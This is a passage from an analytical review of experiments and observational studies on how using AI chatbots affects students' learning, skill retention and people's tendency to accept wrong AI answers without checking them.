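| Barcaui | 85 students tested, of 120 | GPT-4 | Preparing a presentation | −0.68 SD after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 students | GPT-4o | Reading and writing an essay | +0.28 SD at once, +0.21 SD after a week |

### Why the results differ

The disagreement may come from study time. It can't come from the choice of model, because studies on both sides used GPT-4o. Contractor and Reyes distinguish between AI's effect on how long students work and its effect on how much they learn per minute. Study time varied little in their lab, where students had little else to do and most used the full 35 minutes. Barcaui's students worked at home, and those with ChatGPT spent little more than half as long as those without it. The two results are compatible if AI helps students learn more per minute but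 also lets them finish sooner. Students may not spend the time they save studying, and Contractor and Reyes themselves warn against concluding that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

The tasks also differed in what the AI could take over. In mathematics practice, pupils solve problems to build the same skill that the exam measures, so a pupil who copies a solution misses the practice she needs. At Middlebury, the tests asked about facts and concepts that students could learn by reading. Writing, including editing and note-taking, took up just over half of the control group's time, and handing some of it to the AI left more time to read. In Lodge and Loble's terms, part of the drafting was extraneous to what the tests measured, though it would not have been if they had tested writing.

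However, students with AI access spent only 4.4 percentage points more of their time reading and searching, or about a minute and a half of a 33-minute session. The control group read and searched for about 14.5 minutes and improved by 25.7 points. Even if all of that improvement came from reading, in proportion to the time spent, another minute and a half would add only about 2.5 points, much less than the 7.2 that AI access added. Most of the 7.2 points must have come from something else, most likely the explanations students got from ChatGPT. Asking it to explain a concept was their most common use, found in the chat records of 56% of the AI group.

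Answers were much easier to get in the experiments that found harm. Liu and colleagues' participants faced questions with one short answer, which the AI already had, and they had nothing to gain from learning the method. GPT-4 could likewise solve Turkish pupils' practice problems for them. ChatGPT could write Middlebury students' essays, but the students knew that a test would follow and that each correct answer would earn them a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes, so they had a reason to understand the subject as well as finish the essay. None of the trials randomly assigned this incentive, so we can only guess how much it mattered.

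Differences among the learners may also explain some of the disagreement. Middlebury students are academically strong, averaging 1386 out of 1600 on the SAT, and in the July version of the analysis the quarter with the lowest scores gained almost nothing. Contractor and Reyes also cite a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. People who already know a field may be better at learning from an answer they didn't write, since they can see what is good about it. But Barcaui's students were undergraduates too, so skill alone can't account for the results.

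### Delegating or asking for explanations

The explanation researchers favour most is that having AI do the work harms learning, while using it for explanations helps. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. On later problems without the AI, they solved 65%, while people who had asked it for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant read the chat records and sort the students by how they had used ChatGPT. On the test a week later, students who had used it only for help with their own work still scored 0.24 SD higher than the control group. Students who had ChatGPT do the work submitted first essays that graders rated 1.5 SD better than the control group's, but their second essays, written without it, were no better.

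In all of these comparisons, people chose how to use the AI. Someone who asks for hints may be more interested in the subject or more willing to make an effort, and might have done better on the test anyway. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, for example, the 12% of the AI group who reported not using the AI solved 89% of the later problems, against 77% for the control group. Both had worked without AI, so the assistant can hardly have caused the difference. People who ignore an assistant seem to be better at fractions, or more determined, than the average participant. The groups had done about equally well on three problems at the start, but these were too few and too easy to measure ability or determination well.

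Another weakness of the Middlebury comparison is that very few students delegated everything. In the October version, the research assistant put 9% of the AI users, or about seven people, in this category, and they scored 0.24 SD below the control group a week later. In the July version, a language model sorted the conversations and put 32% of the AI users in the category, and they scored 0.19 SD above the control group. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The estimate changed sign with the sorting method, so it can't support a firm claim about how delegating everything affects test scores.

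Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different ways of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered some learners towards explanatory use, and in four, those learners scored higher on later tests. Hints raised scores by 0.18 SD in Bastani and colleagues' experiment, and written guidance raised them by 0.22 SD in a trial by Gallegos. Hou and colleagues had learners follow a structured sequence of prompts and found a gain of 0.78 SD. Kreijkes and colleagues required learners to take notes alongside the AI, which raised scores by 0.13 to 0.14 SD, but taking notes may have helped by itself.

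The other two trials found no benefit. Students did no better with a tutor that Bassner and colleagues had designed to guide them step by step than with ordinary ChatGPT. Franco and colleagues gave students written guidance, which made them paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores. This suggests that pasting questions was not the main cause of poor learning. How students use AI does seem to matter, but asking them to use it well sometimes changes their behaviour without changing what they learn.

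Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested AI explanations when participants could not delegate the work to AI. They gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Participants with ChatGPT's hints learned more than those without any. The experiment found no significant difference between ChatGPT's hints and the tutors' hints, but this does not prove the equivalence claimed in the title, because the groups may have been too small to reveal a difference.

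### Why averages across studies mislead

Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a widely read meta-analysis in May 2025 in a journal from the publisher of *Nature*. They pooled 51 studies, according to the National Education Policy Center, and concluded that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations (SD). That would be about three times the average effect of human tutoring programmes, which Contractor and Reyes give as 0.29 SD. Wang and Fan also suggested that governments promote ChatGPT in schools and universities, GovTech reported.

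The journal retracted Wang and Fan's analysis on 22 April 2026, so their figure should no longer count as evidence. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* had argued that the two researchers made many errors in extracting data from the original studies. The editor wrote that discrepancies in the analysis had undermined confidence in its conclusions, and that Wang and Fan had not responded to letters about the retraction.

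Other meta-analyses also report large benefits. Fan, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, pooled 36 studies with 7,229 participants and found an average benefit of 0.50 SD. They list six earlier meta-analyses, whose estimates for learning or achievement run from 0.39 to 0.86 SD. These averages and most of the trials above measure different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Fan and colleagues count motivation and attitudes as learning outcomes, along with exam scores, and include students' ratings of themselves. They examine whether seven features of the studies, such as subject and duration, affect the results, but these features don't include whether students could use AI during the final assessment.

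Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, did examine this, for ten studies of programming education with 1,069 participants. Across all ten, students who had learned with AI scored 0.14 SD higher in exams than students who hadn't, a difference that could be luck. In three of the studies, however, the AI group could use AI in the exam itself. Separating these from the other seven gives a very different picture:

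| Exam conditions | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies together | 0.14 SD | −0.18 to 0.47 |
| AI group could use AI in the exam | 0.76 SD | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| Nobody could use AI in the exam | −0.06 SD | −0.36 to 0.24 |

The overall average describes neither kind of exam, and it depends on how many studies of each kind researchers ran. If both kinds had counted equally, the average would have been (0.76 − 0.06) / 2 = 0.35 SD. A reader might then have concluded that AI helps people learn to program, although the students' learning would have been the same. The 0.76 compares students who had an assistant in the exam with students who didn't, so it measures assisted performance. Only the −0.06 measures what students could do alone, and its interval is wide enough to include both a moderate loss and a moderate gain. Six of the ten studies did not assign students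 at random.

Even an average restricted to randomised experiments combines very different uses of AI. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 experiments other than their own and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. In the results given in their July version, pupils with GPT Base lost 0.19 SD, students with an AI tutor built around their course text gained 0.34 SD, and pupils in classes where a teacher guided the use of a chatbot gained between 0.21 and 0.26 SD. The comparison groups vary as well. Kestin and colleagues, for instance, compared a purpose-built AI tutor with active classroom teaching, which is harder to beat than studying alone. An average over such different lessons is of little use to a school deciding whether to let pupils do their homework with ordinary ChatGPT.

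## Effects over months and years

The experiments described so far lasted minutes or weeks, but many pupils will use chatbots throughout their schooling. A school could hardly assign pupils at random to use or avoid AI until graduation, and it couldn't enforce the assignment at home. Researchers studying longer periods therefore have to compare people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, and work out how much of the difference AI caused.

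### How difference-in-differences works

Economists often handle this problem with a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, some pupils at a school start using AI in January and others never do. The table gives each group's average exam score before and after January.

| Group | December | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using AI in January | 102 | 85 | −17 |
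| Never used AI | 98 | 101 | +3 |

Between December and July, the AI users' scores fell by 17 points while the other pupils' scores rose by 3, so the AI users lost 20 points relative to the others (−17 − 3 = −20). The 16-point gap in July understates this loss because the AI users had been 4 points ahead in December, and their 17-point fall understates it because the July exam was easier.

This calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI the users would also have gained 3 points. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the two groups' scores moved together in the months before January. If so, the assumption is more believable. The check can't detect something else that happened to the AI users in January itself, such as an illness that made them fall behind and turn to a chatbot.

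In reality, pupils start using AI in different months. For pupils who started in month *g*, researchers take the month before as the baseline and calculate the effect in each later month *t*:

Effect(*g*, *t*) = [*Y*(*t*) − *Y*(*g* − 1)] for these pupils − [*Y*(*t*) − *Y*(*g* − 1)] for pupils who never started

Here *Y* is the average score in a given month. The researchers then average the results for all pupils who had been using AI for the same length of time.

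### Two and a half years in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, applied this method to 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked the pupils when they had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it, most often the Chinese chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek, and the rest were the comparison group. The bureau also supplied up to 30 months of exam scores and homework-platform records of when pupils opened and submitted each assignment.

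Strömberg and colleagues rescaled all scores so that 100 was the average for pupils not using AI. Six to ten months after pupils started using it, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. But their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. The loss built up over about six months and then levelled off. It was about 5% for pupils who reported using AI for an hour a week or less, and 30% for those who reported five hours or more.

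The researchers also looked at the exams that decide which senior high school or university a pupil can attend. Pupils who had started using AI at least two years earlier scored 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18% lower on the university one. The average loss among all users was about 7% on each exam. Strömberg and colleagues explain that these exams cover several years of material, much of which recent users had learned before they had a chatbot.

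### How large the loss is

The 20% loss on monthly exams equals 1.4 standard deviations. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls the loss extraordinarily large by the standards of education research and contrasts it with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations from AI tutoring in Nigeria.

Part of the reason is that the researchers averaged each pupil's scores over seven to nine subjects. Good and bad results partly cancel out, so averages vary less between pupils than scores in any one subject do. The SD was 14.7 points for the averages and 26.2 for mathematics scores. A loss of 20 points in the average is 20 / 14.7 = 1.4 SD, but the loss of 22 points in mathematics is only 22 / 26.2 = 0.84 SD. Most other studies measure one subject, so 0.84 SD is the fairer figure to compare with their results.

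It is still more than four times the 0.19 SD that Bastani and colleagues' Turkish pupils lost. Strömberg and colleagues describe their results as similar to those from Turkey, but they compare percentages of the average score (20% and 17%), which don't account for how much pupils' scores vary. Months of use could do more harm than four 90-minute sessions, but the gap is wide enough to justify a close look at the Chinese data.

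Averaging the eight subjects halves the SD, which is an oddly large drop. If the subjects have equal spread and a correlation of *r* between each pair, the variance of the average is (1 + 7*r*) / 8 of the variance in one subject. Halving the SD cuts the variance to a quarter, so *r* would have to be 1/7, or about 0.14. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. Pupils who are good at physics are usually good at mathematics too, so 0.14 is surprisingly low. Other researchers should examine the records before anyone relies on the exact size of the effect.

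### Who lost most

Strömberg and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to what they call homework outsourcing, a form of delegating use. Pupils who didn't use AI almost never averaged less than 50 minutes per assignment. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% averaged less than 50 minutes, and half averaged less than 45. These pupils got very high homework scores and very low exam scores. Users who spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time.

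Riley (2026) writes in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* that the half who took under 45 minutes had essentially stopped doing homework independently. This is plausible, but the researchers had only the times and scores, not the pupils' questions to the AI. In the podcast summary *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, Henkel (2026) describes the roughly one in five users who kept up their homework time as pupils who used AI for help instead of offloading. These pupils had not been stronger before they started using AI, but they chose to keep working, perhaps because their parents were watching or because they knew how to learn from a chatbot. Strömberg and colleagues therefore warn that requiring the others to spend longer might not restore their scores.

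Lost homework time also seems too small to explain the 20% drop in exam scores by itself. The pupils studied for 42 to 44 hours a week, including lessons, and AI saved them 2.2 to 2.8 hours, or 5 to 6%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that solving problems teaches more per hour than other study, that it prepares pupils to follow the next lesson, and that pupils probably delegated other schoolwork as well.

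The pattern across subjects is harder to explain. Pupils used AI most for mathematics (66%) and English (55%), and only 30 to 40% used it for each of the other subjects. But users lost the most marks in the social sciences, about 27%, compared with 22% in science and mathematics, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. At most half of the users can have used AI for politics or geography. If those pupils accounted for the whole loss, they must have lost more than half their marks in these subjects. Otherwise, either pupils under-reported which subjects they used AI for, or AI lowered their scores in subjects where they did the work themselves.

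### Did AI cause the loss?

In the World Bank article, Demombynes suggests another possible cause. Many Chinese children stay behind when their parents move away for work, and the children's schoolwork suffers. If some of them also started using AI at that point, a difference-in-differences analysis would wrongly attribute the harm from their parents' absence to AI. Strömberg and colleagues had tested for such shocks by looking at pupils who weren't using AI, and found only five whose average fell by more than 20% within six months. Since 20% was the average loss among users, shocks would have had to affect a large share of them just as they started using AI. Demombynes accepts that shocks probably played a minor role.

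The pupils who never adopted AI are a minority, and by 2025 they may have been atypical. But in the months before users started, their exam scores were within about 0.2% of never-users' scores, and the two groups' scores moved almost in parallel. Strömberg and colleagues also repeated the analysis after adding pupils who had not yet started using AI to the comparison group, and the estimates for every outcome matched the originals to the second decimal place. It is strange for the estimates to match so closely when the comparison group has grown so much, so this check is less reassuring than it looks.

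Henkel also objects that the study gives little information about the quality of the exams. Teachers write the monthly exams and might have changed them as their pupils began using AI. However, AI users also lost about 23% on exams that were identical across the county, and outside experts set and mark the entrance exams.

The starting dates are a more serious weakness. Teachers told pupils to check when they had registered for an AI app, but nobody verified that they did. Strömberg and colleagues reason that if pupils had given dates that were too late, their scores would have begun falling before the reported month, which did not happen. If the dates were too early, the loss would only have seemed to build up more slowly.

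That reasoning doesn't apply to the earliest users. Among pupils who had used AI for five months, the estimated loss was about 25% in early 2023 and about 16% by June 2025. The loss shrank similarly among pupils who had started in October 2022, so differences in who took up AI don't explain the change. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils or teachers were learning to cope with AI. But pupils with five months' use in February 2023 must have reported starting in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and Doubao appeared only in August 2023. These pupils may have used a weaker tool or given the wrong month. A start date that is too early should make the estimated loss smaller, but theirs was the largest, so something other than chatbots may have lowered their scores.

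Few pupils used AI that early, so these early users can't account for most of the 20% loss on monthly exams. They matter much more for the entrance exams, because the losses of 18% and 24% come from pupils who said they had started by June 2023. Pupils also sit each entrance exam only once, so researchers can't check for parallel trends. The evidence that AI use lowered monthly exam scores is fairly strong, but the long-run figures are much less certain.

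### Problems that are easy or hard to hand over

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used records from ALEKS, an American online mathematics platform, rather than asking students about AI. They compared two kinds of problem. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems, which require students to read a graph and move points or lines on the screen, were much harder to hand over. If students were delegating their work, they should have sped up on word problems after ChatGPT's release but not on graph problems.

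The researchers analysed 3.2 million learning interactions between 2015 and 2025. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to their time on graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high-school courses and 9.0% in middle-school courses, with no detectable change in grade 5. The age pattern makes sense if older students have more freedom to use AI while they work.

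This is also a difference-in-differences design, but it compares types of problem instead of types of student. The starting point is ChatGPT's public release, so students don't have to remember when they first used AI. The design also doesn't require finding students who never used it. A cohort with weaker mathematics after the pandemic, or students with troubles at home, should do worse on both types of problem.

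Students might still have become faster at word problems for some harmless reason. To check, Rismanchian and colleagues examined an ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course new students can take. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. The table shows how word problems changed relative to graph problems over eleven quarters.

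| Measure | Unsupervised test | Supervised test |
|---|---|---|
| Time per problem | −11.6% | No detectable change |
| Odds of a correct answer | +85% | −25% |

Students sped up only when unsupervised. The accuracy data come from much smaller samples (6,698 supervised and 3,223 unsupervised answers) because the researchers kept only questions that ALEKS had assigned at random. The platform usually picks questions to suit the student, which would have distorted the comparison.

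Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If students had been getting 80% right, their odds would be 80/20 = 4, and a 25% fall would lower the odds to 3, or 75% right. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a fall from about 80% to about 60%, but a drop that large would cut the odds by more than 60%. By a standard conversion, a 25% fall in odds is about 0.16 SD. This estimate averages over everyone who took the test, including students who never used AI, so the loss among heavy users could be considerably larger. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% fall to a 44% fall.

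Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could plausibly make students' answers better without supervision and worse with it. But the pattern could also have two separate causes, with students using AI on unsupervised tests and a decline in reading skills making word problems harder for everyone. The unsupervised improvement then wouldn't show that AI had caused the supervised decline. Declining reading skills wouldn't explain why students spent less time on word problems only when unsupervised, but that finding doesn't measure how much they remember, only how they work.

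The learning records and the placement tests also come from different groups of students, so the researchers can't link any one student's delegated practice to a wrong answer on the test. Four of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The study is stronger evidence that many students delegate mathematics practice than it is for any particular estimate of how much they lose by it. Repeating it with later data will be difficult, because newer AI systems can read graphs and operate a browser, which leaves few problems that students can't hand over.

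### Students who changed how they used AI

*Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati, 2026) followed 68 students through a university course on reading and criticising research papers. The students could use AI for weekly assignments if they reported how they used it, and 23 did so at least once. They then did the same kind of work without help in three exams during the term.

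| Exam | Average of AI users | Average of non-users |
|---|---|---|
| First | 71.2 | 79.6 |
| Second | 70.6 | 74.7 |
| Third | 80.5 | 82.2 |

Only the gap in the first exam was statistically significant. Sixteen of the users relied on AI for no more than a third of their assignments, and most of their use came early. On average, three of them used it for each assignment before the first exam, but only one did after the second. Park and colleagues conclude that many students saw how their habits affected their exam scores and adjusted their use without being told to.

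The average scores fit that explanation imperfectly. The gap narrowed between the first two exams because non-users did worse, not because users did better. The study also had no scores from before the course. If students who were new to research papers were more likely to ask AI for help, they could have started behind and caught up through practice, regardless of how they used AI.

The seven heavy users, who relied on AI for at least half of their assignments, scored 7 to 8 points below the light users throughout, and two of them increased their use during the term. After the first exam, one of them started having AI summarise every paper, and her scores fell from 65% to 48% and then 38%. Another heavy user asked for help with language, ideas and difficult concepts but never for a finished answer, and improved from 69% to 79%. These are only two students, but their results show why frequency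 of use is a poor guide to what people learn.

Exams alone don't seem to make students adjust. The Chinese pupils sat one every month, and their losses still grew for half a year. Strömberg and colleagues point out that the cause of a gradual decline is hard to see. A teacher who sees only one subject may not be alarmed either, because drops of 20% in a single subject happen in about 4% of cases even among pupils without AI. The university students also had less to gain from delegating, since their assignments counted for completion, not quality. The Chinese pupils' homework scores rose when they delegated, which could easily persuade them that they were doing well.

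### Skills people already have

Delegating to AI may prevent students from forming a skill, and it could also lead experienced professionals to lose one they have used for years. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the video during an examination. It recognises images and is not a language model.

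Doctors still did some colonoscopies without the system, so Budzyń and colleagues could measure their unassisted performance. In these colonoscopies, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the marks search less attentively without them.

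Budzyń and colleagues measured how much the AI users changed but had no comparison group whose change they could subtract. If patients were healthier in the later months, or doctors were busier, detection would have fallen without any loss of skill. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Data from doctors at similar centres without AI over the same six months would have made the evidence much stronger. The study also can't establish whether the doctors had lost the ability to spot adenomas or had merely stopped looking as hard, a change they might reverse within days.

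A 2026 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* argues that AI use erodes specific skills, while basic mental capacities are more resilient. The Polish results are consistent with the first claim, since spotting adenomas is a narrow skill. School exams can't settle the second claim because they test subject knowledge rather than capacities such as attention or memory. The Chinese pupils' losses in subjects where few of them reported using AI might reflect a broader decline in concentration, but lost study habits or inaccurate survey answers could produce the same pattern. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to test pupils' attention and memory directly, before and after a long period of AI use.

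## Accepting an AI's answer without checking it

People can also fail to use a skill they still have. Checking an AI's answer takes effort, and the answer usually looks fine. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments measured how often people do this when the answer is wrong.

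### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave's experiments used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, reworded because many people know the originals. Each problem has a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately. In the best-known original, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Checking an answer takes only seconds and simple addition.

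In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window beside each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, along with a short explanation. It responded normally on any other subject.

| Condition | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
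| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 25 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when its answer was wrong (Shaw and Nave give the second figure as 15). These averages include people who never consulted the chatbot. Participants opened the chat on just over half of the problems. When they did, they accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

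Across the study's three experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong accepted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. Press reports often say that people accept about 80% of wrong answers, but Shaw explains in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that this figure comes from the first experiment.

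Many people who accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot would have made the same mistake alone, so it did not mislead all of them. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 54% of the problems wrong. If those who opened the chat would have done equally well without it, wrong advice cut their accuracy from 46% to about 20%. It therefore misled about 26 in 100 of them and confirmed a mistake that another 54 would have made anyway.

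Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. Some of the increase was justified, because people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the problems, averaged over right and wrong advice, roughly 5 points more than people without it. The other 6 points or so were extra overconfidence. People working alone already overrated themselves by nearly 20 points.

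### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on all but one problem, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per problem. The time limit cut accuracy on the problem without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it didn't measurably change how often people accepted wrong advice. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure solved 71% of problems when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong.

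The third experiment tested whether 450 participants would check more if they had a reason to. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, and the feedback also let participants discover that the chatbot was unreliable.

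| Problems solved | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback helped most when people had no chatbot. Because the paid group could solve more problems alone, wrong advice lowered their performance more, by 18.7 points compared with 11.7, even though they rejected more of it. These differences are imprecise because each person did only one problem without the chatbot.

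In the combined data, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept wrong answers. People who did well on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to accept them, and so were people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The link with trust was the most consistent. In the second experiment, only trust, of the three traits, predicted whether people followed the chatbot once they had opened it. But participants rated their trust after solving the problems, so their experience with the chatbot may have influenced the ratings.

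### When relying on the AI raises accuracy

Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*, and the two effects from the first experiment stay fixed at 25 and 15 points. The average change in accuracy from having the AI is then:

25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 15

This is positive when *p* is greater than 15/40, or 37.5%. With the unrounded effects, the break-even point is 36%. An AI that is right 90% of the time would raise accuracy by 21 points. Even Shaw and Nave's chatbot, which was right only half the time, helped people on average.

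The break-even point also shows that participants did not surrender completely. Someone who copied every answer would be right as often as the AI, so the average participant would gain from copying only if the AI was right more than 45.8% of the time. The actual break-even point was lower because participants rejected wrong answers almost three times as often as right ones.

However, the two effects vary. In the third experiment, the same calculation gives a break-even point of 31% for people without payment and feedback, and 53% for people with them. An expert who is almost always right without an AI gains little from using one and can lose a lot by copying its mistakes. People may also check less as an AI becomes more reliable, which would make each remaining error more likely to go unnoticed.

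Average accuracy also counts every error equally, though a wrong medicine dose matters more than a wrong quiz answer. It doesn't show whether people make the same errors, either. Suppose three colleagues each answer 85% of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their majority answer is right about 94% of the time (0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15). If all three copy an AI that is right 90% of the time, their majority answer is right only 90% of the time, even though each of them has become more accurate. They also never disagree, so they have less reason to recheck an answer. The real loss would usually be smaller, because people's mistakes are seldom unrelated. The bat and ball problem, for example, leads many people to the same wrong answer.

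### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice even when other information contradicts it. Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias concerns specific errors, while people who surrender to AI stop deliberating altogether. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says that a person using a calculator stays in charge of the reasoning, whereas someone who surrenders adopts the AI's decision as their own without noticing.

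The experiments don't establish that difference. Shaw and Nave count every acceptance of a wrong answer as surrender, so they would include a participant who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. Their results are strong evidence that automation bias extends to chatbots. It is plausible that participants stopped thinking, but some may have thought about the wrong answer and still accepted it.

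Another objection is that the participants' trust was reasonable. ChatGPT usually gets short arithmetic problems right, and nobody had told them that this version had been set up to give wrong answers. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender is not always irrational. When the AI is right, Nave says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), "it makes sense to surrender to it". But users don't know beforehand when it will be right, so a better test is whether their trust changes with the AI's reliability.

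Other teams don't appear to have published a direct replication of Shaw and Nave's experiments, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant's accuracy affects how much people trust it. Participants answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation went on to trust a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the consistently right assistant persuaded people 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48%, but this difference was not reliable.

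So people can adjust their trust, but they need to find out when the AI was wrong. Jones and colleagues had chosen hard questions, on which students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants therefore had little chance of noticing errors by themselves. They also started out trusting the assistant and mainly learned to distrust it, rather than gradually coming to trust it. In a further experiment, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

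Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out reasonable trust as the reason people accept an AI's answers by using an AI that was almost always wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always made up an answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a later experiment, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

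Some participants in that later experiment gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so they should have answered only when they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. They still declined to answer only 2% of questions with AI available, compared with 21% without it. The effect was just as strong in an experiment where the AI's answer appeared unprompted, as summaries in search engines do.

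Marcoccia and colleagues argue that accepting the AI's advice can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and stronger models such as GPT-5.5 answered many of the same questions correctly, so it isn't foolish to expect a chatbot to be right about films. The experiments do show that people seldom say "I don't know" once an AI has offered an answer, so they lose a protection against error that matters most when the AI can't answer correctly either.

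### Whether seeing the reasoning helps

Reasoning models often show their steps, or a summary of them, which might help users notice mistakes. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The percentages below are calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

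| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Explanation supporting the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures support a milder conclusion. The full reasoning made people accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, so the share of correct judgments rose from 54% to 60%. But it didn't help them catch errors. Arguments for and against the answer may have helped slightly, though with only 25 people in each group, a difference of six points could easily be due to chance.

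People may not be reading the steps in an AI's explanation closely. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment with deliberately flawed reasoning, in which people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. Someone who already believes that the ball costs 10 cents has little reason to look for a mistake in an explanation that ends with 10 cents.

### Mistaking the AI's knowledge for one's own

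People who can easily look something up may come to feel that they know it, which is an illusion of understanding. In 2015, the psychologists Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported that people who had just searched the internet for explanations rated themselves as better able to explain unrelated subjects. The searches had taught them nothing about those subjects, so the higher ratings suggest that they had mistaken access to knowledge for knowledge of their own.

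The illusion differs from the "Google effect", in which people remember less of what they expect to find online. Someone can sensibly decide not to memorise a train timetable and still know that she hasn't. The illusion is dangerous because people don't notice what they don't know, so they see no reason to study or ask for help.

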